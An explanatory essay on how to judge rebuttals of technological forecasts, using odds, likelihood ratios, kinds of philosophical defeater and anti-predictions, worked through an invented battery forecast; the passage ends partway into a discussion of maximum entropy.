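# How to weigh a rebuttal of a technological forecast

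## Forecasts, rebuttals and what a rebuttal can do

A technological forecast is a claim about whether or when a future technology will arrive, or how it will behave once it exists. The forecaster gives the claim a probability, either explicitly ("70% within ten years") or by implication, with a word like "probably". A rebuttal is an argument against any part of a forecast, and the critic is the person who makes it. Most people who come across such an exchange are neither the forecaster nor the critic, and they have to decide what to believe after hearing both.

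A rebuttal should usually make a listener somewhat less confident in the forecast. Some rebuttals should make the listener drop it, and others should change nothing, however well the critic argues. Telling these cases apart takes some simple arithmetic and a few distinctions from philosophy.

### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Odds express that probability as a ratio of the chances for the claim to the chances against it. A credence of 25% means one chance for the claim and three against it, so the odds are 1:3. A credence of 70% means odds of 7:3. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a percentage, so 7:3 becomes 7 ÷ (7 + 3) = 70%.

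The base rate is the probability of a claim judged from similar past cases alone, without the forecaster's particular evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. A ratio above 1 favours the forecast, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's estimate.

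Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new information, joins these quantities in one line:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* explains that the starting probability is a personal judgement and only the update follows a fixed procedure. Two people who start far apart may therefore still disagree after seeing the same evidence. But if they agree on its likelihood ratio, they must multiply their odds by the same number.

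In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% probability to a new type of battery being on sale within ten years. Similar past claims about new batteries came true 25% of the time. Her evidence, which includes cost data from a pilot production line, has therefore raised her odds from 1:3 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of 7.

Counting cases makes the 7 easier to understand. Imagine 100 past claims of this sort, of which 25 came true and 75 did not. Suppose evidence as good as hers existed for 14 of the 25 successes (56%) and 6 of the 75 failures (8%). Such evidence is then seven times as common among the successes. Of the 20 claims that had it, 14 came true, which is 70%, or odds of 7:3. Only the ratio of the two percentages matters, so 28% and 4% would give the same final odds.

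The forecaster never stated the ratio of 7 that we got by working backwards. It follows from her 70% only if she started at the base rate, as she did in the battery example (25%). If she had started at even odds without saying so, her evidence would have a ratio of only 7/3, and a listener who applied that ratio to the base rate would reach odds of 7:9, or about 44%. So it helps to ask a forecaster where she started.

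The base rate also answers the very common objection that something unforeseen might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that anyone who makes a prediction has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere. The battery forecaster presumes, among other things, that no mineral shortage or cheaper rival will turn up. The objection is therefore always true, but the 25% already accounts for it, because unforeseen trouble stopped some of the past batteries too. To tell the listener something new, the critic has to name a particular obstacle and give some reason to think it more likely here than it was in the earlier cases.

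### Three kinds of defeater

Philosophers use the word "defeater" for a consideration that removes or reduces the justification for a belief. A critic of the battery forecast could offer an opposing, undercutting or higher-order defeater, and each calls for a different response.

An opposing defeater is evidence that the forecast is false. Suppose the critic reports that the new cells lost most of their capacity within months in an independent laboratory's durability test. Few people will buy a battery like that, so the result is a reason to expect that no such battery will be on sale, whatever one thinks of the cost data. An opposing defeater need not be conclusive. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist then tells him that they are not. The ornithologist could be mistaken,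 but his word is still a reason to deny the conclusion. Pollock calls this a "rebutting defeater", but "opposing" is a safer name where "rebuttal" covers every kind of reply.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the forecaster's evidence does not support the forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red, but they may still be red, since red things also look red under red light.

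For the battery, the critic might find that the pilot line's accounts leave out the cells that failed inspection. The cost per usable cell is then unknown, and the figures no longer show either that the battery will be cheap enough to sell or that it will be too expensive. If the critic then recalculates and finds that a usable cell costs twice as much as its competitors, that is a further claim, and it opposes the forecast. Critics often present the two claims as one, and a listener has to separate them to decide how much to revise their view of the forecast.

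Cost data may be wrong, or they may be accurate but a poor guide to the cost of mass production. Strictly, Pollock's term "undercutting defeater" covers only the second flaw, which affects the inference from evidence to conclusion, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts attacks on a premise in a separate category. The distinction matters more to logicians than to someone adjusting a credence. Either flaw removes a reason for the forecast without providing a reason against it, so "undercutting" can serve for both.

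A higher-order defeater is evidence that the forecaster's reasoning or judgement is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the standard case, in which a pilot, Aisha, reads her gauges and works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs pilots' thinking without their feeling it, and where they get this kind of calculation right only half the time. She now has reason to doubt her calculation, even though she has learned nothing new about the fuel. Bias is a more everyday source of the same doubt. If the critic reveals that the battery's manufacturer pays the forecaster, readers have less reason to trust her reading of the evidence, although the durability of the cells and the cost of making them haven't changed.

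This differs from undercutting because a forecaster who learns that money has probably swayed her can't be sure she reasoned well. If she learns only that the accounts left out the failed cells, she can still maintain that she reasoned well from the figures she had. Philosophers disagree about how evidence of bias should affect her belief about the battery, and some say it shouldn't affect that belief at all.

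A listener is in a simpler position. Later in Pollock's swan story, a reliable man named Simon warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning takes away the listener's reason for believing Herbert, though Herbert may have been right about the swans by accident. Similarly, the manufacturer's payments give anyone relying on the forecaster's word less reason to believe the forecast. They matter much less to someone who has the cost data and can redo the analysis, just as someone reading Aisha's dials from the ground has no reason to worry about her oxygen. But someone with the cost data should still ask whether the forecaster chose which data to show.

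A critic's argument can have a defeater too. The forecaster may reply that the laboratory tested an older design of the cell. The cells still failed, but the result now bears very little on the battery that is supposed to go on sale. Or she may show that the laboratory misread its instruments and the cells never failed. Either reply restores most or all of the confidence in the forecast that the test had removed. A listener who hears the critic but not the reply may therefore have too little confidence in the forecast, just as one who never heard the critic has too much.

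### Overturning a forecast and lowering confidence in it

A rebuttal overturns a forecast if it lowers a listener's confidence so far that the listener should no longer believe the forecast or act on it. A weaker rebuttal may still lower confidence, sometimes by a lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar line between complete and partial defeat. In its example, a man hears pattering on his window and believes that it is raining. His wife then comes in dry and says that a neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. If she is plainly serious, his belief is no longer justified, but if she has the look she wears when she is teasing him, he should only be less sure.

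Pollock's theory leaves little room for becoming less confident in a belief without giving it up. On his account, if two equally reliable people come in from outside and one reports rain while the other reports none, the right response is to withhold belief. In *Defeat*, a survey of the philosophical theories, Simion counts the failure to cover partial defeat among the main limits of Pollock's view. She defines defeaters as facts that a person is in a position to know and that reduce the probability of the belief on the evidence. It is hard to weigh rebuttals of technological forecasts without some graded account like this, because the forecaster gave a probability of 70%, and a company that must choose its equipment this year cannot put off the decision.

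Whether a rebuttal overturns a forecast or only lowers it depends partly on the decision at stake. Rudner (1953) made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that we should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill, but that we can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

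Weather forecasters have a simple model for calculating how probable an event must be to justify precautions. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) describes it in terms of the cost of taking precautions and the larger loss if the event happens without them. To keep average losses as low as possible, people should take precautions whenever the probability of the event is higher than the cost divided by the loss. Stephenson gives 1/10 as a typical ratio for users of weather warnings, so they should act when the probability is above 10%.

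Suppose two bus companies are building depots, and each will lose 10 million if the new battery arrives and its depot cannot handle it. Fitting out the depot in advance would cost the first company 1 million and the second 5 million, so their thresholds are 10% and 50%. At the forecaster's 70%, both should fit out their depots. After a critic replies, both companies reasonably lower their estimate to 40%. The first should still fit out its depot, but the second should not, since it would be spending 5 million to avoid an average loss of 4 million. The same rebuttal has overturned the forecast for the second company and only lowered confidence in it for the first, even though both give the battery the same probability.

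Someone who would be ruined by a single very bad outcome has reason to act at a lower probability than the one that minimizes average loss, and to accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's worked example, a false alarm rate of 8% minimized the average loss, while a rate of 23% minimized the risk of very large losses. When no decision depends on the forecast, 50% is a reasonable threshold for believing it, because below that the forecast is more likely false than true.

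This does not mean that the stakes should change the credence itself. Rudner would resist separating the two so cleanly. He answered the objection that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave acceptance to others by arguing that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. He may be right, but a listener who reports "40%" still gives both bus companies a figure they can use, instead of quietly choosing a threshold for them by reporting "refuted".

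### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

The most common mistake in judging these exchanges is to treat a forecast as false because the case for it was bad. Anyone can argue badly for something true. The Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* traces the mistake to the assumption that, because a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion, an unsound argument guarantees a false one.

A critic who discredits the cost data for the battery has removed one argument for the forecast. The forecaster may have others, and on Pollock's theory a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated. Even if the critic discredits all her evidence, a listener should return to the base rate of 25%, which is still enough for the bus company with the 10% threshold. To lower the listener's estimate further, the critic needs evidence against the battery itself or an argument that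 25% was the wrong base rate.

The Fallacy Files allows an exception for claims that are very improbable to begin with, and the arithmetic supports it. If only one in a hundred similar claims had come true, a listener who discarded the forecaster's evidence would still give the forecast a 1% chance of being right. That is low enough to reject it for most purposes, even if the critic offered no evidence against it.

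To weigh a rebuttal, a reader first identifies what the critic attacks and judges how much support for the forecast survives. This includes checking whether the critic's confident denial rests on anything more than the number of other ways things could turn out. The reader then considers which of the people involved has more information, which is more expert on the disputed point, and how their earlier judgements have turned out. Finally, the reader combines all of this into one credence.

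## Working out how far a rebuttal lowers a forecast

How far a rebuttal should lower a forecast depends on which part of the case the critic challenges and how much of the listener's confidence rested on that part. The calculation is short when the critic offers opposing evidence, but undercutting takes more care because philosophers disagree about what an undercutting defeater attacks and what it needs to work.

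### What an undercutting defeater attacks

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the evidence would be there unless the conclusion were true. The omission of failed cells from the battery accounts fits this definition, because it could make the costs look low even if the battery never goes on sale.

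Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, objects that an undercutting reason works only together with a belief about where one's conclusion came from. He imagines a woman who decides that some milk is fine, thinking she is going by taste alone when she is also relying heavily on smell. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. On Pollock's definition, the warning should undercut her belief about the milk, but Sturgeon thinks she may reasonably keep it, since as far as she knows she didn't use smell to form it. His other case is a worker who sorts two varieties of object on a conveyor belt entirely by smell but believes that she does it by sight. A warning about her sense of smell gives her no reason to change her mind either. Evidence against a conclusion needs no such belief about one's own grounds, so Sturgeon concludes that the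 two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects both the objection and the conclusion. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, sets out the central argument, which considers someone with equally strong reasons for and against a claim. If she must believe that the reasons are equally strong before one cancels the other, then opposing evidence needs a belief about one's grounds after all. If she need not, Casullo sees no reason to require such a belief for undercutting.

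McGrath agrees with Sturgeon about beliefs that come straight from experience, such as the taster's, but defends Pollock about beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. He uses one of Sturgeon's own examples. A pollster asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. She infers that roughly 87% of all Texans will vote that way, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. McGrath holds that she can no longer draw the inference, even if she mistakenly thinks that her conclusion came from some other source.

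A technological forecast is an inference from costs, trends or past cases, so McGrath's defence applies to it and Pollock's definition can stand. Sturgeon's cases are still a practical warning to listeners, who often can't say where their 70% came from. An undercutter removes whatever support the attacked evidence gave the forecast, so listeners need to know how much support that was before they can work out how far to lower it. When critics discredit the best-known argument for a technology, as they often do, a listener who never relied on that argument should stay at 70%.

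### Telling the kinds apart by their probabilities

We can use probability to sort defeaters. A finding opposes the forecast if it would lower the estimate of someone who had never heard the forecaster's evidence. It undercuts that evidence if it brings the evidence's likelihood ratio closer to 1. The durability test opposes the forecast because it would lower the estimate of someone who knows only the 25% base rate. The missing cells would leave that person's estimate at 25%, but they undercut the cost data by lowering its likelihood ratio from 7 towards 1.

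One finding can both undercut the evidence for a forecast and count against the forecast itself, as McGrath notes in passing. Suppose the accounts leave out the failed cells because most of the cells failed. The cost figures are then worthless, and a high failure rate is also a bad sign for any product that a factory must make by the million. A listener who only discounted the cost figures would stop at odds of 1:3, or 25%. But if such failure rates are three times as common among batteries that never reach the market as among those that do, the odds fall to 1:9, or 10%.

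A rebuttal can turn evidence for a forecast into evidence against it. Suppose firms close to a launch keep their costs secret, and firms that publish good figures are mostly looking for rescue money. If such publications are twice as common among the failures, their likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the forecast falls to 14%, even though the critic has said nothing new about the battery, only about how to read the figures. Discrediting evidence usually lowers a forecast no further than the base rate, but in this case the forecast falls below it.

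Pollock distrusted probability as a measure of an argument's strength. In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij identifies two main reasons. First, people draw conclusions from several premises at once, but two claims can each be probable while their combination is not. Second, probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, which seems to mean that mathematicians were justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Verheij replies to the first that nobody should freely combine conclusions that are merely probable, and to the second that an ideal standard of justification can differ from what people are justified in believing at the time.

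But Verheij's probabilistic account has trouble distinguishing Pollock's two kinds of defeater. He counts a reason as defeated only when it loses all its strength. If the probability of the battery, given the cost data and the critic's finding, is zero, then the probability of no battery is 1. A finding that breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion therefore also proves the opposite conclusion. Verheij attributes this to his strict notion of defeat. The test above avoids the problem by allowing a likelihood ratio to shrink without reaching zero.

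A harder problem is that two situations can have the same probabilities and differ in what has happened to the evidence. Suppose a full-scale factory opens and its audited costs are good enough to justify a 90% forecast for the battery. The forecast is 90% with or without the pilot figures, so by the test above, the audit has undercut them. Yet nobody has found anything wrong with them. They have become redundant, because they were only ever a clue to what the factory's costs would be. Some philosophers conclude that sorting defeaters properly requires knowing what causes what, as well as the probabilities. Someone who only wants a number for this battery can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who plans to use the same accounts to judge the firm's next product, because figures that are merely redundant are still reliable.

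### Subtracting evidence and adding evidence against

A complete undercutter reduces a likelihood ratio to 1, which is why the battery forecast returns to its base rate of 25%. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, derives the general result from Bayes' rule with an example about colour vision. Someone who is 80% sure that a wall is red looks at it, sees red, and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. She should return to 80%, or to 40% if she had started there. She has no reason to go to zero or to 50%.

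Among the 100 past claims, evidence as good as the forecaster's existed for 14 of the 25 successes and 6 of the 75 failures, so 14 of the 20 claims with such evidence came true, or 70%. Suppose that firms routinely leave out their failed cells, so that good figures are as common among the failures as among the successes, at 42 of the 75. Then 14 of the 56 claims with good figures came true, or 25%. If the fault is milder and good figures turn up for 14 of the 75 failures, then 14 of 28 came true, so the likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 3 and the forecast from 70% to 50%.

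The critic often discredits only some of the evidence. Suppose the forecaster's ratio of 7 combined a factor of 3.5 from the cost data with a factor of 2 from a carmaker's advance order. Without the cost data, the order still gives odds of 2:3, or a probability of 40%.

The two ratios can be multiplied only if the order adds information beyond the cost figures. If a critic discovers that the carmaker had seen only those same figures when it placed the order, the order adds nothing, and the forecast drops to 54% even if nobody disputes the costs. If the cost figures are also discredited, neither they nor the order supports the forecast, and only the base rate is left.

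For opposing evidence, suppose that a result as bad as the laboratory's durability test is ten times as common among batteries that fail to reach the market as among those that succeed. The result then has a likelihood ratio of 1/10, which lowers the odds of success from 7:3 to 7:30 and the forecast from 70% to about 19%. If the critic has also completely undercut the forecaster's evidence, the same result lowers the odds from 1:3 to 1:30, or about 3%.

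Small objections add up in the same way. An opposing finding with a ratio of 1/2 lowers 70% to 54%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 37%. Neither alone would persuade a listener to stop believing the forecast, but together they would. Pollock's earlier theory did not allow for this, but in 2001 he accepted that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument can still weaken the support for its conclusion, and that several defeaters can sometimes together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone.

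Pollock continued to deny that two arguments for a conclusion can support it more than the stronger one does alone. Calculating with odds gives a different answer, and that answer seems right, at least for forecasts. Low costs and a genuinely separate advance order should persuade a listener more than low costs alone.

### When the rebuttal itself may be wrong

Listeners can rarely be certain that a critic is right. Suppose it is 60% likely that the accounts leave out the failed cells, and that if they do, the forecaster's evidence is worthless. There is then a 60% chance that the right credence is 25% and a 40% chance that it is still 70%. The listener should take the weighted average:

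0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 70% = 43%

Writing s for the probability that the undercutter is sound, the general formula is:

new credence = s × (credence without the attacked evidence) + (1 − s) × (credence with it)

The value of s depends on the critic's argument and partly on how much the critic knows about the disputed point. This form of the formula treats the fault as all or nothing. If a sound objection would only weaken the evidence, the first term uses the forecast that the weakened evidence supports. For the milder fault, which leaves the forecast at 50%, the average is 58%.

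The formula also works only if the fault itself is not evidence for or against the battery. If firms hide failed cells mainly when their batteries are bad, the omission is evidence against the battery, and the first term should be lower than 25%.

The least obvious condition is that s must be the listener's probability that the objection is sound after seeing how favourable the evidence is. Favourable evidence should make the listener more suspicious if a flawed method is more likely than a sound one to produce it. Going by the count of past claims, honest accounts look as good as the forecaster's for 20 batteries in 100. Suppose accounts that leave out failed cells look that good for 80 in 100, whether or not the battery later succeeds. A firm that hides its failures is then four times as likely as an honest one to have accounts this good. A listener who thought the omission 60% likely before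 opening the books should think it 86% likely after seeing the figures. The forecast then falls to 31%, rather than the 43% it would be with s left at 60%.

The same averaging works for replies to the critic. A decisive reply fully restores the forecast, but a stand-off is harder to handle. Suppose the forecaster says that the laboratory tested an older design of the cell, the laboratory says that it tested the current one, and the listener trusts them equally. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls claims caught in such a tie "provisionally" defeated. Nobody should accept them, but they can still stop people from accepting other claims that depend on them. So the listener should not ignore the durability test just because the forecaster disputes it. There is a 50% chance that the test counts and the forecast should be at 19%, and a 50% chance that it doesn't and the forecast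 should be at 70%, which gives an average of 44%.

Pollock treats mutual accusations similarly. If Smith and Jones each call the other untrustworthy, and a listener has no other evidence, the listener should accept neither accusation.

### One route or many

So far the battery forecast has depended on a single product. Many forecasts are broader and come true if any one of several technical routes succeeds. Suppose the forecaster said only that some new type of battery would go on sale within ten years, and suppose three chemistries each have an independent 33% chance of doing so. The probability that all three fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30%, so the forecast is again 70%.

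A critic who proves that one of the three chemistries can't work lowers the forecast from 70% to 55%. Ruling out a second lowers it to 33%, and ruling out the third lowers it to zero, so the falls grow from 15 percentage points to 22 and then 33. Ruling out one chemistry has about the same effect as opposing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and ruling out two has the effect of a ratio of about 1/5. An obstacle that blocks all three at once also lowers the forecast to zero. If such an obstacle is only 50% likely, it halves the forecast to 35%, unless the forecaster had already allowed for it in the 33% estimate for each chemistry.

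The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics habitually stop once they find a reason a particular system might not work. A forecaster has to ask whether any system would work, because an engineer who meets an obstacle can replace the faulty part, do without it or redefine the problem. Critics of the Montgolfier or Wright brothers would have been right that balloons and aeroplanes would never fly as birds do, but wrong to infer that people would never fly. Similarly, someone could have shown from sound physics that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, yet computers kept improving because transistors replaced the tubes.

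Gwern extends the point to rebuttals that rest on mathematical proof. A critic may prove that computers cannot solve a problem such as protein folding efficiently in the worst case, and conclude that no computer will ever solve it well. Even if the proof is correct, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the worst cases may never come up in practice or an approximate answer may be good enough. A listener can then accept the proof and keep most of their original confidence in the forecast.

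Gwern allows exceptions, such as when a law of physics rules out every route at once. A valid disproof of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, would show that the information in the brain disappears within minutes or hours of death. A shared bottleneck can have nearly the same effect. Gwern compares two ways of producing highly optimized human genomes. Iterated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations. There is probably only one effective procedure for that, so if it fails, the whole method fails. Genome synthesis means assembling the DNA from scratch, which several techniques might achieve, so an obstacle to one technique matters less. Gwern would bet on synthesis arriving first, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

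This is a good reason to check which methods a critic hasn't ruled out, but Gwern's examples make the case look stronger than it is. Most of them are technologies that worked, and a list of successes can't show how often another method remains when one is ruled out. Two of the main examples, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, pursued several methods in parallel because, as Gwern says, money was no object, whereas a battery company may be able to afford only one.

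Gwern treats an error of twenty years as minor, which is reasonable if the question is whether a technology will ever arrive. But the battery forecast has a deadline of ten years, so it is false if no chemistry succeeds until year fifteen. The wording also determines how many routes could make a forecast true. There are several for "some new type of battery" but perhaps only one for "this company's battery".

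### Forecasts that need every step

Other forecasts come true only if several steps all succeed. If a battery needs a new material, a working cell, a cheap process, a safety certificate and a buyer, and each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the forecast has a 33% chance of coming true. A story made of five likely steps sounds much more likely than that. Pollock's theory would not correct this impression, because he held that an argument is as strong as its weakest part, which here would be 80%. Verheij points out that this rule goes beyond what probability theory allows, and that Pollock adopted it so that a reasoner could calculate quickly.

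One good objection can halve a forecast of this kind. If a critic lowers the probability of a single step from 80% to 40%, the whole forecast falls from 33% to 16%. To answer the objection, the forecaster has to name another way past that step, or at least give some reason to expect one. It isn't enough to say that engineers usually find a way.

Critics can abuse the same arithmetic by adding steps that the technology doesn't need. Gwern gives the example of a critic who assigns a 10% chance to each of four steps in cryonics: dying in a hospital, being frozen within a few hours, the storage company staying solvent, and regrowing a healthy body. Multiplying these gives one chance in 10,000. But people can die elsewhere and still be frozen, nobody knows how many hours are too many, patients can stay frozen even if the company goes bankrupt, and a regrown body is not the only good outcome. Judging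 each step in isolation can also make the figure too low. A company that has already produced a working cell and a cheap process probably has money and good engineers, so its chance of getting a certificate is better than the average company's.

Forecasters make the matching mistake when they treat dependent routes as independent. Suppose all three chemistries need the same new membrane, which has a 50% chance of working, and each chemistry has a 66% chance of succeeding if the membrane works. Each chemistry still has a 33% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 48% instead of 70%. Adding more chemistries that need the membrane could not raise that probability above 50%.

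When routes share a weakness, a listener who hears that one has failed should ask why before revising the forecast, because the size of the revision depends on the cause. If the critic shows that a patent dispute has blocked one chemistry, the forecast falls only from 48% to 44%, since the other two are unaffected. If the critic can report only that one chemistry has failed, the shared membrane may be to blame, and the forecast should fall to 22%. If the membrane is definitely to blame, none of the three chemistries will work.

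### Rebuttals aimed at the forecaster's judgement

McGrath thinks that Sturgeon was really describing a higher-order defeater, which casts doubt on the person who weighed the evidence. If the milk taster had known that she relied on smell, she would have learned from the warning about her nose that she had formed her belief unreliably. McGrath therefore counts higher-order defeat as a third kind of defeat, separate from Pollock's two.

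It is hard to say what someone should do when her reasoning is called into question. In Schoenfield's variant of the story of the pilot short of oxygen, the pilot is at first 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her dials, reasons correctly and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen has made her reasoning no better than chance. Many philosophers, including David Christensen and Katia Vavova, think she should go back to about 50%. Others, including Thomas Kelly and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, deny that she should give up her confidence. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, she should ignore the warning and stay confident, because before take-off she would have said that, given what the dials show, the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

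One proposed solution is for the pilot to treat her own reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer, and learn from its reading. If the instrument turns out to be broken, she undoes the change that the reading caused, and Bayes' rule works as usual. Schoenfield argues that this fails when her doubt is about what the dials support. For the pilot to return to 50%, the dials alone must support neither answer, and only the dials together with her judgement can support one. But she judged that the dials alone show enough fuel. Once she accepts this solution, she has to regard that judgement as false, so she can't coherently make it.

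As an alternative, Schoenfield tentatively distinguishes the credence people would give instantly from the one they would give after careful thought. In forming their instant credence, they can treat their considered one as an instrument without paradox. Schoenfield says this describes what she does when she gives up a belief in such cases, but she doesn't claim that an ideally rational person would do the same.

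These difficulties don't arise for a listener who doubts the forecaster, since Schoenfield grants that Bayes' rule works perfectly well when we learn that a friend or a thermometer is unreliable. Suppose the listener has no access to the cost data and knows only that the forecaster expects the battery to arrive. If she is right seven times in eight, whether the true answer is yes or no, her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 7/8 divided by 1/8, or 7, which raises the listener's probability from the base rate of 25% to 70%. If learning that the manufacturer pays her lowers the listener's estimate of her reliability to six times in ten, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability should be 33%. If the listener concludes that she is no better than chance, the probability should return to 25%.

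Payment is more likely to bias a forecaster in one direction than to make her wrong in both. Suppose she now says yes to 95% of the batteries that will succeed and to 60% of those that will fail. Her "yes" is then about 1.6 times as likely for a success as for a failure, which puts the battery's chance of success at 35%. Her "no" would be far more informative, because she says it of only 5% of the successes and 40% of the failures. That ratio of 1/8 would lower the chance to 4%.

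The table applies these calculations to the forecast of 70%, with a base rate of 25%. The rows on routes use the three independent chemistries.

| What the critic shows | What happens to the estimate | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that the listener never relied on is bad | Nothing | 70% |
| One of three independent routes is closed | The other routes remain | 55% |
| The evidence is weaker than it looked | Its likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 3 | 50% |
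| The evidence is probably worthless (60% likely) | Average of 25% and 70%, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4 | 43% |
| The forecaster is right six times in ten, not seven in eight | The ratio of her word drops from 7 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Two of three independent routes are closed | One route remains | 33% |
| The evidence is certainly worthless | Return to the base rate | 25% |
| There is strong evidence against the battery | Odds multiplied by 1/10 | 19% |
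| An obstacle blocks every route | Nothing remains | 0% |

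## Anti-predictions and arguments against anthropomorphic reasoning

Critics sometimes deny a forecast with great confidence even though they have found no fault in the forecaster's evidence and have none of their own. They only point out how many other outcomes are possible. That can be a good reason for doubt, but its strength depends on how they count those outcomes. Critics often rely on the same counting when they object that a machine won't behave as a person would.

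### What an anti-prediction is

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, recalls a news story about a new lottery in Australia. A man in the street said he would play, and put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. He treated "win" and "not win" as equal possibilities, although the first covers one combination of balls and the second covers millions. Telling him "you won't win" would take no special knowledge of the lottery, even though it would seem a bold claim about the future and he could protest that nobody can prove it.

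Yudkowsky calls a claim like this an antiprediction. It sounds confident and denies a specific outcome, but it follows only from spreading probability over many alternatives. His other examples come from television science fiction, where aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and human feelings. He would deny that real aliens have a sense of humour. To people, this sounds like a prediction that aliens have a peculiar defect, because everyone they know has a sense of humour, but Yudkowsky thinks he is only declining to bet on a small part of the range of possible minds.

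The lottery player's mistake is called privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility without evidence that favours it over the rest. Technology forecasters make the same mistake when they add detail without evidence for it, such as predicting that the new battery will go on sale in the spring of the fourth year. If a listener gives a 70% probability to the battery arriving within ten years, and has no reason to prefer any of the 40 quarters, they should give that spring less than 2%. A critic who says "it won't be that spring" therefore has about a 98% chance of being right. The listener should still give 70% to the battery arriving within ten years, because the critic has disputed only the date.

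### How much evidence overcomes one

The standard example is a process whose speed is a complete mystery. For all anyone knows, it could take anything from a nanosecond to a century. One way to express this ignorance is to spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase gets the same share, so that "one to ten seconds" is as likely as "ten to a hundred seconds". A century is about 3.2 billion seconds and a nanosecond is a billionth of a second, so the scale covers about 18.5 powers of ten. The stretch from one year to three years is a factor of 3, or 0.48 of a power of ten. Its share is:

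log₁₀(3) ÷ 18.5 = 0.48 ÷ 18.5 = 2.6%

Someone who knows nothing about the process can therefore announce, with 97% confidence, that it won't take one to three years.

Suppose a forecaster who has studied the process says it will take one to three years. A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1:38, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 38 would raise it to 50%. That is a high ratio for one piece of evidence but not for several combined. The battery forecaster's cost data had a ratio of 7. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong would have a combined ratio of 49, which would make "one to three years" 56% likely.

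Everyday evidence can also overturn far more extreme anti-predictions. Suppose the lottery has ten million combinations, and the man opens a newspaper and sees his numbers printed as the winners. The newspaper prints the right numbers 99% of the time, and a misprint could show any other combination. If he has won, the chance of seeing his numbers is 99%. If he has lost, it is 1% divided by ten million, or one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is about a billion, and he can now be 99% sure that he has won, so it would be wrong to insist that he must have lost because there were so many other combinations.

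So an anti-prediction defeats a forecast only when the forecaster has little evidence. It supplies a starting probability, but when similar past cases exist, their base rate is usually a better one because it comes from how things turned out. A critic who lists a thousand ways the battery market could develop hasn't given a reason to go below 25% for the battery.

Yudkowsky checks the strength of his own predictions by asking what he thinks he knows and why he thinks he knows it. A listener can ask a critic the same question. If the critic's only answer is that the forecast is one of many possible outcomes, the listener should still accept whatever the forecaster's evidence supports.

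### The choice of scale

The weak point of an anti-prediction is the scale on which the critic spreads the probability. On a logarithmic scale, the claim that the mysterious process will last more than ten years gets about 5%, because ten years to a century is one power of ten out of 18.5. If the critic instead spreads probability evenly over the hundred years, the claim gets 90%, because 90 of those years come after the tenth. Two critics who know equally little can therefore reach opposite conclusions with nearly equal confidence.

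The endpoints of the scale also affect the probabilities. A lower limit of a nanosecond rules out almost nothing, but it places nearly half of the probability on durations shorter than a second. If the process can't take less than a day, the logarithmic scale covers only 4.6 powers of ten, and the remaining outcomes get larger shares of the probability.

| How the critic spreads probability | "One to three years" | "More than ten years" |
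|---|---|---|
| Evenly over powers of ten, from a nanosecond to a century | 2.6% | 5% |
| Evenly over powers of ten, from a day to a century | 10% | 22% |
| Evenly over years, from zero to a century | 2% | 90% |

The claim "It won't take one to three years" is reasonable on any of these scales, but "It won't take more than ten years" depends entirely on which scale the critic picked. A listener can test any anti-prediction by recalculating it on another plausible scale, and should give it little weight if it no longer holds.

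People who make anti-predictions often appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which tells them to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what they know. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four outcomes at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, while one outcome at 70% and three at 10% each have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Entropy is always highest when the outcomes are equally likely, so the principle seems to produce definite probabilities from ignorance.

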